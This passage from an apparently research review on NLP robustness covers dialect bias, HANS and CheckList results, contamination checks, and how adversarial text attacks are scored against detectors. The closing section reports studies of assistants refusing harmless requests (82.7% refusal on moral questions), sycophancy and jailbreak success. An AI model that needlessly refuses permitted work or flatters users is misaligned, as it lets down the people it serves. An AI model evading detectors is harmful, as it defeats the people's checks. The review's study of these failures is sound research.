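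Lin and colleagues also applied dialect rules to the standard questions, and the losses were notably smaller than with the speakers' versions. Speakers had changed whole phrases, such as replacing "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", which no grammatical rule would do. Rule-based tests may therefore understate the problem for real users. But some of these changes are as much informal rewording as dialect, and the study did not test informal questions in standard English, so it cannot separate the two effects. Asking models to translate a question into standard English first did not close the gap, and it made the answers longer and more expensive.

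Later work has found similar gaps elsewhere. *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (2026) describes a 2025 benchmark of five less-studied English dialects in which scores fell consistently across 12 datasets. Researchers still use VALUE, for instance in *DiaLLM* (2026), which adapts models to dialects. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that even Claude Opus 4.1 had difficulty identifying and writing English dialects, and argues that a model can't reliably understand a request if it can't tell where the user's English comes from. That conclusion goes too far, since a person can understand a Nigerian speaker without knowing where the speaker is from.

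### When dialect changes the judgement of the writer

Several groups, including Maarten Sap and colleagues, found in 2019 and 2020 that hate speech classifiers are biased against African American English. According to Ziems and colleagues, these classifiers are more likely to label text as hate speech if it comes from a mostly Black region. As a result, a moderation system may remove harmless posts by the people it is meant to protect from abuse.

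Some of the bias probably comes from individual words. In African American English, "I divorced his ass" can mean "I divorced him", where "ass" works almost like a pronoun. Ziems and colleagues warn that software may misclassify such constructions as obscene. The speakers who reviewed VALUE found them sensitive for the same reason, so the researchers left them out of the review. A classifier that treats the word as a sign of abuse errs in the same way as the systems that flagged reclaimed slurs in HateCheck.

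The bias may be harder to see in models that write text. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and others, which found that dialect triggers covert biases in areas important to social justice. They also cite evidence that speakers of various English dialects perceive chatbots' replies to their dialect as more negative than replies to standard English. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) found that questions in African American English affected a model's accuracy, the sophistication of its reasoning and the stereotypes in its explanations. A benchmark that only counts correct answers would miss the last two effects, and training on rewritten questions, which recovered much of RoBERTa's accuracy, would not necessarily remove them.

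## Did larger language models remove these failures?

Larger models removed some of these failures. By 2023, the best fine-tuned models lost almost no accuracy on many shifted sentiment tests, but models with up to 13 billion parameters still failed simple CheckList tests and much of HANS. There is less evidence about the leading models of 2026, because researchers rarely run the old tests on them.

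### Nineteen models on 101 pairs of datasets

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues went through 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and listed the training and test sets used to study robustness. They kept 101 pairs and fine-tuned 19 models, from a T5 with 60 million parameters to Meta's OPT with about 13 billion.

On 14 pairs of datasets, at least one model scored above 90% on the dataset it was trained on and lost no more than three points on the other. Gupta and colleagues advise against further robustness research on these pairs, which include SST-2 and IMDb, the film reviews used in the 2020 study. Trained on SST-2, the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored 96.0% on SST-2, 95.3% on IMDb and 97.5% on Yelp.

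Calderon and colleagues warned that a small gap can hide a loss if the new text is easier, but the loss here is slight. A T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 98.6% on Yelp after training on Yelp, so training on film reviews instead lowered the larger model's score by only about a point. DeBERTa-v3 Base, with only 184 million parameters, also had a small gap on one pair, going from 91.4% on IMDb to 91.1% on SST-2. This fits the 2020 finding that size had little effect on the generalisation gap.

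Other pairs of training and test datasets remained difficult. Models trained on MNLI lost at least 14.8 points when they had to judge sentences from dialogues. Nearly all the pairs for fact-checking and for recognising paraphrases still caused large losses. No reading comprehension model kept an F1 above 90 on a new source.

For challenge and contrast sets, Gupta and colleagues looked only at models that scored at least 85 on the source dataset, since developers might deploy those. The table compares the best score among these models with an earlier result. BERT's figures for HANS average its scores on examples where each rule gives the right answer and examples where it gives the wrong one.

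| Test | Earlier model | Earlier score | Best score in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, lexical overlap | BERT | 56 | 98.9 |
| HANS, subsequence | BERT | 52 | 70.3 |
| HANS, constituent | BERT | 57 | 71.2 |
| IMDb contrast set | BERT | 84.2 | 95.7 |
| BoolQ contrast set | RoBERTa | 71.1 | 79.3 |
| PAWS question pairs | Best of several | 42.6 | 50.9 |
| ANLI, third round | RoBERTa | 22.1 | 49.6 |

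Sentiment classifiers passed their challenge sets, while models for the other tasks failed many of theirs. Based on the scores for the three equally large parts of HANS, no accurate model in the study can have scored more than about 80% overall. The paper lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, which cannot be right if the scores for the parts are correct. RoBERTa Large had already reached 77.1% in the 2020 study by Tu and colleagues, who trained for longer, so using thirty times as many parameters improved the score very little. DeBERTa-v3 Base scored 98.5% on the lexical overlap part, though it is only half the size of RoBERTa Large.

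Better training data may help more than size. Gupta and colleagues also trained the largest T5 on WANLI, an NLI dataset that crowd workers wrote with a language model, and it no longer failed on any part of HANS. But they judged failure by how far the model's HANS score fell below its WANLI score, which was only 78.3%, so a low HANS score was less likely to count as a failure.

### Basic skills and consistency

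All 19 models scored above 89% on detecting duplicate questions, but their accuracy on CheckList's 53 tests for the task was much lower, and the smallest OPT model scored only 51%. Each model scored above 95% on fewer than 45% of the tests. On seven tests, which cover five capabilities, no model exceeded 60%.

Within each family, larger models usually did better, but the gains levelled off well below a perfect score. On several tests, accuracy fell by ten points from one size to the next. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned two newer models with 13 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Tülu 2, and neither did better than the largest T5. As with the original CheckList results, some of the variation in accuracy may come from the training run.

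Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 that Google had trained to follow instructions, was tested on contrast sets with eight solved examples in its prompt. It had already trained on the ordinary training data for all but one of the tasks. It still scored much higher on the original questions than on consistency, the share of sets in which it got every version right. Asking it to reason step by step never improved consistency, and taking a majority vote over several chains of reasoning helped on only two datasets.

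Part of that gap follows from how consistency is defined. A model must answer the original example correctly to be consistent on a set, so when both scores count exact answers, consistency can't exceed accuracy on the originals. If a model answers 90% of all examples correctly and its errors fall at random, it will be consistent on about 59% (0.9⁵) of five-example sets.

Flan-T5-11B was much more consistent than the 2020 models on four datasets, including IMDb and Quoref. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores were higher than theirs, but its consistency did not improve as much. Llama 2 and Tülu 2 were less consistent than Flan-T5 on average.

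### How often does an attack really succeed?

Gupta and colleagues also found that the usual measure of an automatic attack makes models look weaker than they are. The usual success rate counts edits that change the right answer as well as the model's, and it assumes that the system has no defence. Their stricter measure is

success rate = (1/|C|) Σ_{x in C} W(x′) · R(x′) · S(x′),

where C is the set of texts that the model classified correctly and x′ is the altered version of x. Each of the three factors is 1 or 0. W is 1 if the model gets x′ wrong, R is 1 if a detector accepts x′ as real text, and S is 1 if the right answer has stayed the same.

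Suppose an attack changes a model's answer on 90 of 100 texts, but in 36 of those the edit also changes the correct answer. The detector catches 44 of the remaining 54, which leaves ten successes. Excluding both groups lowers the attack's success rate from 90% to 10%.

The detector was a BERT model trained to tell ordinary examples from TextFooler's output. A detector that rejects everything would stop every attack, so Gupta and colleagues also report its false-alarm rate, which was 6.6% on MNLI and 0.8% on a set of news articles. GPT-4 judged whether the right answer had changed.

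With these corrections, TextFooler's success rate against the largest GPT-2 on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. This was a favourable test for the defence because the detector had been trained on TextFooler's edits. The detector had not been trained on DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, but DeepWordBug's average success rate on MNLI still fell by 51.5 points. For three of the five attacks on MNLI, about 40% of the edits changed which answer was correct.

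The low figures also have weaknesses. GPT-4 was wrong about 10% to 20% of the time, which is a lot when the final rate is 6%, and the study attacked only 100 examples from each dataset. More seriously, the attacks were not designed to evade the detector. They stopped as soon as the classifier changed its answer, whereas a determined attacker would keep searching for an edit that fools both. The new rate therefore shows that attacks designed for an undefended model work poorly on a defended one, but not how a defended model would do against an attack designed for it.

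### ChatGPT in February 2023

Three months after ChatGPT's release, *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on AdvGLUE's public development set and ANLI's third round, without training it on the tasks. The samples were small because OpenAI did not yet offer an API for ChatGPT.

| Test | Items | ChatGPT's error rate | Lowest error rate of nine other models | Guessing |
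|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 148 | 39.9% | 40.5% | 50.0% |
| Duplicate questions | 78 | 18.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| MNLI | 121 | 32.2% | 44.6% | 66.7% |
| QNLI | 148 | 34.5% | 38.5% | 50.0% |
| RTE | 81 | 24.7% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| ANLI, third round | 1,200 | 55.3% | 57.7% | 66.7% |

ChatGPT did best on all six tasks, but it led by only one sentence on sentiment and eight pairs on duplicate questions. The duplicate-question test has 78 pairs, so the 95% margin of error on ChatGPT's 18% error rate is about 8.5 points either way. On ANLI, which has a larger sample, ChatGPT was right 44.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% on the same round for an earlier model, RoBERTa, that had been trained on all of ANLI's data.

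The paper calls these figures attack success rates, which it defines as error rates on altered texts whose originals the model got right. But the figures match error rates on all the altered texts. For instance, 59 errors on 148 sentences is 39.9%. The paper gives no scores for the unaltered texts, so readers can't tell how many of the errors the alterations caused.

Size alone made little difference. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, had identical error rates on all six tests, most likely because both gave the same label every time. Flan-T5 and OpenAI's models, which were trained to follow instructions, mostly did better. Some of the apparent robustness in this study is probably the ability to understand the prompt.

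Examples in the prompt can supply that understanding, and larger models make better use of them. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* reports that a model with 530 billion parameters was near chance on HANS without examples and improved greatly with them, while GPT-2 never did much better than chance. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 and Mistral models. One solved example raised NLI scores considerably, and further examples stopped helping after about ten. On nearly every NLI test, scores rose with size across Llama's 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions. Madaan and colleagues also trained two models on the same 2 trillion tokens, and the one with 8 billion parameters never rose above chance on HANS.

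### Does consistency come with accuracy?

*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) argues roughly that robustness follows from skill, so models will do better on robustness tests as they improve. The study gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from IMDb to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each question appeared in 24 settings that combined two wordings of the instructions, two or four solved examples, two levels of randomness in the output, and clean or noisy text. The noise was either a random string around the prompt or an odd character in place of each space. A model counted as consistent on a question if it gave the same answer in all 24 settings.

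Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDb, every model scored between 95% and 97% and was consistent on 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness, and that very high accuracy on a task suggests a model is ready to be used for it.

Accuracy and consistency are partly linked, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. The paper therefore compares each result with a random baseline, which assumes that a model answers correctly in each of the 24 settings with independent probability p, and so gets all 24 right with probability p²⁴. For p = 0.96 that is 38%, far below what the models achieved on IMDb. Below about 80% accuracy, the baseline is practically zero.

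This baseline is too easy to beat, because it gives every question the same odds. Suppose instead that a model firmly knows a share k of the answers on a four-choice test and guesses afresh each time on the rest. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4, and consistency ≈ k.

With k = 0.8, accuracy is 85% and consistency 80%, while the baseline is 0.85²⁴ ≈ 2%. As k varies, consistency changes linearly with accuracy, so accuracy would explain practically all the variance in consistency. Beating the baseline by a wide margin may therefore show only that some questions are easier than others. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found such differences on ANLI in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. Models' successes and failures clustered on particular items far more than expected by chance, most likely because the models share failure points.

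The result is still useful because consistency would have been much lower if odd spacing often made models lose answers they otherwise knew. But the changes tested were mild, and differences between datasets account for much of the 92.4%. Models with nearly the same accuracy on one dataset can differ greatly in consistency. Two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, but the larger was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%.

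The paper's supporting evidence, from an existing benchmark of questions about tables, has a similar problem at low scores, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room to vary. On one financial dataset, the smallest Llama 3.1 model scored 4% and had the highest robustness score of all 14 models, 63%.

Task difficulty also explains much of the link between consistency and accuracy in agents. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), GPT-5 was right 85.9% of the time on tasks where it behaved consistently and 53.1% of the time where it did not. Among easy tasks alone, the difference shrank from 32.8 points to 6.8.

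Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out strong adversarial attacks and edits that change the meaning, which excludes TextFooler and most contrast sets. The study also doesn't cover HANS or many CheckList tests, because these don't compare rewordings. It therefore can't show that a model that has mastered a task would pass any of these tests.

### The same question in another logical form

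*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) offers a counterexample. Gu and Chen wrote 350 simple logic questions, with four variants of each, and ran the models in April 2026. One original question is whether the ground is wet, given that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining. One variant replaces the first premise with the logically equivalent "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Another changes the question to whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.

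| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had been as accurate on the variants as on the originals, it would have been consistent on about 95% of the sets even if its errors were random. Its failures came mainly from the logical changes. It handled 98.7% of the questions put into the passive voice, but 72.4% of those with a reversed "if" sentence. The two 2026 studies agree on surface wording but differ on whether near-perfect accuracy on a question implies that a model can handle other forms of it. In this case, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on the originals did not reliably predict how well it handled the variants.

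More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's consistency on stacked negations from 50% to 94%, but lowered it from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some", where the model often replied that the answer could not be determined. Without those questions, its consistency was 97.7%.

Gu and Chen report no human scores, and people also have trouble with sentences such as "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" Some of the variants may simply be harder questions, as may also be true of Quoref's contrast set.

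### Have the test items leaked into the training data?

Many of these tests have been on the public web for years, and a model that has seen the answers could pass without the skill. Madaan and colleagues looked for this by searching their training data for runs of eight tokens from each test item. They then calculated

estimated gain = score on all items − score on items without such overlap.

If leaked answers had helped, the gain would be positive. Almost no HANS items overlapped with the training data. Many SNLI and MNLI items did, but the gain was close to zero, probably because the overlap came from the premises, which are public texts, and did not include the labels. Almost every ANLI item overlapped for the same reason, which left too few clean items for a reliable comparison.

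This is good evidence about the two models that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves, but much weaker evidence about commercial models, whose training data outsiders cannot search, or about items that reached the training data in reworded form. The ChatGPT study avoided GLUE because all of it might have been in the model's training data, but AdvGLUE's development set and ANLI were public too.

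Ashury-Tahan and colleagues think leakage is unlikely to explain consistency across 24 settings. However, the rewording changed only the instructions for each dataset, not the individual questions. This weakens their argument, because a model that had memorised the label of an IMDb review could give that label under either set of instructions, and would then be both accurate and consistent.

Leakage can also make a model look less robust than it is. If the model has memorised the original questions but not the experts' edited versions, the gap between its scores on the two will overstate its difficulty with the edits.

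### Abandoned before anyone passed them

Madaan and colleagues state that the GPT-3 paper was the only major release paper to report an NLI score, but the Megatron-Turing paper also reported one. Developers generally stopped reporting these tests while models were still failing them. Published scores on HANS, the original contrast sets or CheckList are hard to find for the leading models of 2026.

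Researchers still use HANS, but on old models. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT Base scores 52.4% on HANS after ordinary training, about what BERT scored in 2019. The paper's best correction raises the score to 63.8%.

The evidence for larger models is indirect. In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B did best on the inference datasets where premise and hypothesis share the most words. A model that relied on word overlap, a shortcut HANS tests for, would show the same pattern, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

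*Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses a new contrast set to test whether a classifier can tell misogynistic abuse in mixed Hindi and English from text that quotes or condemns it, the counter-speech problem from HateCheck. A frontier model labelled all 416 items correctly, while simpler classifiers were consistent on at most 82% of the pairs. The paper presents the perfect score as independent confirmation of the labels, although the same model had written the items.

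## How well did a framework from image recognition fit language?

Researchers took many of their ideas about the robustness of language models from work on image classifiers. These ideas assume that a small change to an input does not change the correct answer, that the training distribution is known, that the same input always deserves the same label, and that anomalies resemble items from another dataset. None of these assumptions holds reliably for text, though some of the test procedures based on them have held up better.

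### When a small change alters the answer

An attack on an image classifier usually starts from an image x with the correct label y. It then looks for the change δ that most increases the classifier's error L:

max L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε caps how much the pixel values can change. If ε is small enough, nobody can see a difference, so the new image keeps the label y without a check. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain that Ian Goodfellow and others had proposed this measure as an easily scored toy problem.

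Altered text keeps its label less reliably than altered images do. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that readers can see every change to a sentence and that replacing one word can drastically alter its meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrated this with Shakespeare's "summer's day", where replacing one word gives "winter's day". They proposed judging edits by four separate conditions: the meaning stays the same, the grammar is no worse, few characters change, and readers don't suspect tampering. An edit that keeps the meaning can still change the correct label, as when "why" is replaced with "wherefore" and the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

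The assumption that edits preserve a text's meaning holds much better for typos than for word swaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021), 20 people read texts with character-level changes or minor changes such as a repeated word or a different verb tense. On average, 94% of the texts were understandable and kept their meaning. The paper concludes that other edits, including synonym replacements, deletions and negation, need checking. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common methods of replacing words often produce ungrammatical sentences or change the meaning.

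The harshest estimate comes from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They asked crowd workers about individual word swaps, because people who compare two long texts may overlook a few changed words. For TextFooler, only 24% of swaps got an average rating above "somewhat agree" that the meaning had survived. An attack usually swaps several words, so they estimated the share of valid attacks as

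p(valid) = Σᵢ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the probability that an attack swaps i words and q is the share of acceptable swaps. With q = 0.24, an attack has a 24% chance of being valid if it swaps one word, 6% if it swaps two and about 1% if it swaps three. Hauser and colleagues concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods did not preserve meaning.

That range probably overestimates how many labels are wrong. A swap can change a review's meaning without changing whether the review is favourable, and in the larger study of 378 adults, readers identified the original sentiment of about 72% of altered texts. The formula also treats swaps as independent. If good swaps cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than the formula predicts. Hauser and colleagues thought it more likely that the formula overestimates the number of valid attacks, since readers may reject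 a sentence with several changes even if each is acceptable alone.

Pixel distance is also an imperfect measure for images. *A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (2018) shows a 6 that becomes a 5 when one pixel changes, while shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is a large change by this measure but hardly visible. An image attack can usually avoid the problem by making ε smaller, but a text attack has to change at least one character.

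### What a real attacker needs

Gilmer and colleagues asked whether real attackers would need to make their changes invisible. They sorted attacks by what the attacker can submit and looked for a realistic example of each type.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with no visible change | None found |
| A given input with its content preserved | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to avoid detection |
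| Anything that looks genuine | A disguise that must fool both a camera and a guard |
| Anything with the required content | A spam email that delivers an advertisement |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Many papers had used the example of an attacker who subtly changes a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Text attacks, when used as threat models, have the same weakness. A spammer can rewrite an entire message, so AdvGLUE's limit of changing at most 15% of the words doesn't reflect what a spammer can do.

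An attacker may not need to alter any text. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake. If a spam filter misses 5% of spam messages and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 50 different messages has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of getting at least one through. A defence that blocks clever edits but makes more mistakes on ordinary text can therefore make a system less secure.

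Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, preferred to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack by how often attacks are likely to occur. If a share a of inputs comes from attackers, then

expected accuracy = (1 − a) · ordinary accuracy + a · accuracy under attack.

For example, Pruthi and colleagues tested a spelling defence that replaced unrecognised words with a neutral word. It lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 90.3% to 88.3% but raised accuracy under a one-letter attack from 45.8% to 75.0%. By this formula, the defence is worthwhile if more than about 6% of reviews are attacked this way.

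Hendrycks and colleagues left adversarial examples out of their 2020 study, citing Gilmer and colleagues. That was reasonable for a study of ordinary changes in text. But Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study realistic attackers, and a good score on restaurant reviews is not evidence that a model would withstand spammers if used as a spam filter.

### Which training data counts?

A classifier trained from scratch has one training distribution, so "out-of-distribution" has a fairly clear meaning. A pretrained transformer has at least two, from pretraining and fine-tuning. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies studies of generalisation by five questions: which distributions the test compares, why the researchers ran it, what kind of generalisation they tested, how the data differ, and where the difference came from.

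| Where the data differ | Example |
|---|---|
| Between fine-tuning and testing | Fine-tune on SST-2's film reviews, test on IMDb's |
| Between pretraining and fine-tuning | Fine-tune BERT on medical notes, test on similar notes |
| Between pretraining and testing | Give GPT-3 questions in a prompt, without fine-tuning |
| At several stages | Compare how BERT's and RoBERTa's pretraining affects the shift from SST-2 to IMDb |

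BERT's pretraining text included English Wikipedia. If engineers fine-tune BERT to answer questions about news stories and then test it on Wikipedia articles, the articles are out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning stage but familiar from pretraining. This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants correct answers, but it means a good score may not show that pretraining helps a model handle unfamiliar text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly says that pretraining broadens what a model can handle, but that a model can also look robust merely because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

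Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments from 449 papers, and the published version, *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), covers more than 700 experiments. A growing share relied on what they call an assumed shift, meaning that the researchers claimed to test generalisation without checking how the test data related to the training data. This was most common when researchers tested a pretrained model directly, probably because pretraining collections had become enormous and were often secret. Shaheen and Mendelson also describe the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text as blurred for pretrained models.

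Researchers can measure the overlap if the training data are public. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, estimates with 95% confidence that at least 90% of open models have at most 5% overlap with its unfamiliar training images. It has to rely on indirect evidence for closed models.

Hupkes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from experiments on people. A psychologist can't control what an adult has read or heard, but can ask the adult to conjugate an invented verb, which will be new to them. Suresh and colleagues trained a small model only on stories without typos, so they could be similarly sure that typos were new to it, though the results may not hold for a model trained on the web.

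Most uses of a large English model may be so close to its training data that they don't require complex generalisation. Hupkes and colleagues raise this objection to their own work but take no position on it. They ask researchers who believe it to say so and explain why.

### When the same words need a different label

The same text can need different labels in different sources, whereas a photograph of a dog shows a dog whichever camera took it. In an example from Hupkes and colleagues, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review, so p(y|x), the rule linking text to label, differs between the two sources. A classifier that had learned the correct rule for software reviews would mislabel the mascara review. Adding the product's name to the text solves the problem because the two inputs are then different. The rule can also change over time, as when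 a negative word becomes positive slang, an example in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

The right prediction can change even if every word keeps its meaning. Suppose that "It is what I expected" appears in 2% of positive reviews and 4% of negative ones. If half of all reviews are positive, the probability that a review with this sentence is positive is

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5) = 1/3.

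At a shop where 80% of reviews are positive, the same calculation gives 2/3, so the best guess changes from negative to positive.

Kaushik and colleagues point out in their randomised study of adversarial questions that most papers on robustness assume, without stating it, a fixed rule and a single right answer for each text. Neither assumption is true in general, since two customers can write the same sentence and give different star ratings, and annotators disagree because some labels are matters of judgement. Bowman (2021) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that someone could therefore build an adversarial test set on which a careful person would score 0%.

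A drop in accuracy from one source to another may reflect both the model's mistakes and a real difference in how the sources label text. Hupkes and colleagues found that the vast majority of studies dealt with covariate shift, where only the mix of texts changes. But they generally classified a change of source as covariate shift whenever the task stayed the same, while acknowledging that the labeling rule might have changed too. Their count therefore shows that researchers usually assumed the rule stayed the same, but not how often it did.

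### Anomalies borrowed from another dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues tested OOD detection with text from five outside datasets. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues did not test such pairs of datasets from different tasks, because users seldom send a system text meant for another task.

The outside datasets still allow a controlled comparison of models. Every classifier had to distinguish the same film reviews from the same five sets of text, so BERT Base's large advantage over the word2vec LSTM can't be due to an unusually easy or difficult set. A detector that can't distinguish a film review from a post about motorcycles is also unlikely to detect subtler differences.

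But film reviews and newsgroup posts differ in subject, length, style and purpose, and the comparison doesn't control for these differences, so a detector may rely on any of them. Its success may not carry over to a more realistic problem. Without fine-tuning, for example, RoBERTa's embeddings could identify text from other datasets but not from unseen categories of news.

Arora and colleagues also tested artificial data with 200 numerical features and two classes, where they could change label-related and background features separately. Because they had generated the data, they could calculate the ideal classifier's confidence and the true probability of each example. Even the ideal classifier's confidence detected large background shifts no better than small ones. The weakness therefore comes from using confidence as the score, and a better-trained classifier would not remove it. Real text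 doesn't divide neatly into these two kinds of features, so the experiment shows one cause of failure but not how often it occurs.

### Old failures cited as new ones

Attacks on image classifiers encouraged researchers to look for weaknesses in neural networks generally. Bowman warned that papers often cite the failures of old language models as if they applied to current ones. His main example is Jia and Liang's 2017 test with distracting sentences, which predates BERT. The table gives F1 scores.

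| Passage | ReasoNet ensemble (2017) | BERT Base (2018) | XLNet Base (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD passage | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| With one random distracting sentence | 50 | 72 | 77 |
| With the most damaging of several sentences | 39 | 64 | 69 |

The shortfall from a perfect score had roughly halved in two years, but in 2020 researchers were still citing the original result as evidence about "current deep learning systems". XLNet still lost 12 points when a random distracting sentence was added.

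Bowman also sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed pretrained models. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The typical delay between a model's release and its analysis was nearly three years. Newer models can perform much better than the ones studied. On one test of common-sense reasoning, BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa scored 96%.

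Bowman thought this could do practical harm. A company that sees its system working well may ignore researchers who call it incapable, and then ignore their valid warnings about bias. Underestimating current models also makes it harder to prepare for more powerful ones. Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick that model or a similar one.

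With each new generation of models, developers tend to repeat the tests that earlier models passed but not the ones they failed. The scarcity of HANS and CheckList results for the leading models of 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether those models would pass. Neither BERT's failures on these tests nor a newer model's high score on another benchmark can settle the question.

### What transferred well

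Testing models on a new source without adapting them to it suits language well. Hendrycks and colleagues gave their models no text from that source to learn from, because they wanted to measure performance after an unforeseen change. Developers face the same situation when their users start writing about something new. The method requires correct labels for the new text, but no definition of a small edit. With newer models, researchers also have to report what the prompt contains, since a model can learn the vocabulary or labelling rule of a new source from a few solved examples.

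Measuring abstention also works for text, because FAR95 and AUROC can be calculated for any anomaly score and any kind of unfamiliar input. Abstaining is also sensible in some cases where the other assumptions fail. For example, if a classifier receives "it doesn't run" without the name of the product, the right label can't be determined, and a good test should give credit for abstaining.

Comparing many models on the same distribution shift has been the most useful of these practices. Earlier work had shown that every language model had adversarial examples, which did not help developers choose between them. Hendrycks and colleagues compared thirteen models on the same changes in text and found that some were much less fragile than others. Difficult questions and wrong labels affect all the models, so they distort the differences between models less than any single score. The comparison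 is less fair when only some models' pretraining data covered the new source.

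## What did these tests miss about assistants that write text?

A classifier picks a label from a fixed list, so its answer is either right or wrong. An assistant that writes text can also invent facts, flatter the user, refuse harmless requests or help with harmful ones. The classifier benchmarks of 2019 to 2022 did not measure these failures, but separate tests of generated text were already detecting some of them. The classifier benchmarks still matter because later researchers borrowed their methods and assistants face similar problems, such as recognising a question they can't answer.

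### Failures without a label

An assistant that answers from memory can cite a study that doesn't exist, which researchers call hallucination. A model that marks its answer in a passage can't make this error, though it may mark the wrong words. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, measured hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its scoring penalises guessing more than admitting ignorance. On difficult questions, all but three of the models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A test that makes the model choose a label every time can't distinguish guessing from admitting ignorance, because the model has no way to say it doesn't know.

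Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear. A film review has the same label whoever submits it, and ordinary test items contain no user to please. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets that tend to cause misbehaviour. They then measured how often each model showed a given behaviour before and after:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

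The sycophancy shift is the increase in a model's rate of sycophantic replies after fine-tuning, divided by the largest possible increase. A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, is a shift of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Qwen3-32B had an average shift of 0.17, while its average score on three capability tests rose by 0.6 points. Ministral-3-14B had a shift of 0.44, but its capability score fell by 6.7 points, so some of its bad replies may have been errors rather than sycophancy. An invariance test like those in CheckList could catch some sycophancy by adding the user's opinion to a factual question and checking whether the answer changes. It would be less useful for detecting excessive praise of a user's poem, because feedback on a poem has no single correct version.

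When a request is harmful, a correct and detailed answer can be the worst possible outcome. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary assistants with versions trained to reason step by step. The safety score, which is the share of adversarial prompts that fail to draw out a harmful response, fell from 80% to 20% in models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. But reasoning models in the study scored 70.8% on one mathematics test, compared with 49.8% for ordinary assistants, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen an improvement.

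The same study found needless refusals. When asked whether the behaviour in short scenarios was morally wrong, ordinary assistants refused to answer 0.5% of the time, while models fine-tuned on worked examples of reasoning refused 82.7% of the time. Accuracy fell from 59.1% to 25.7%, but the last figure is hard to interpret because it and the refusal rate add up to more than 100%. Either some responses counted as both or the two rates cover different sets of responses.

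A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that measured only harmful compliance, so a safety test also has to measure needless refusal, just as HateCheck includes both hateful and harmless examples.

### What tests of generated text found in 2020 and 2021

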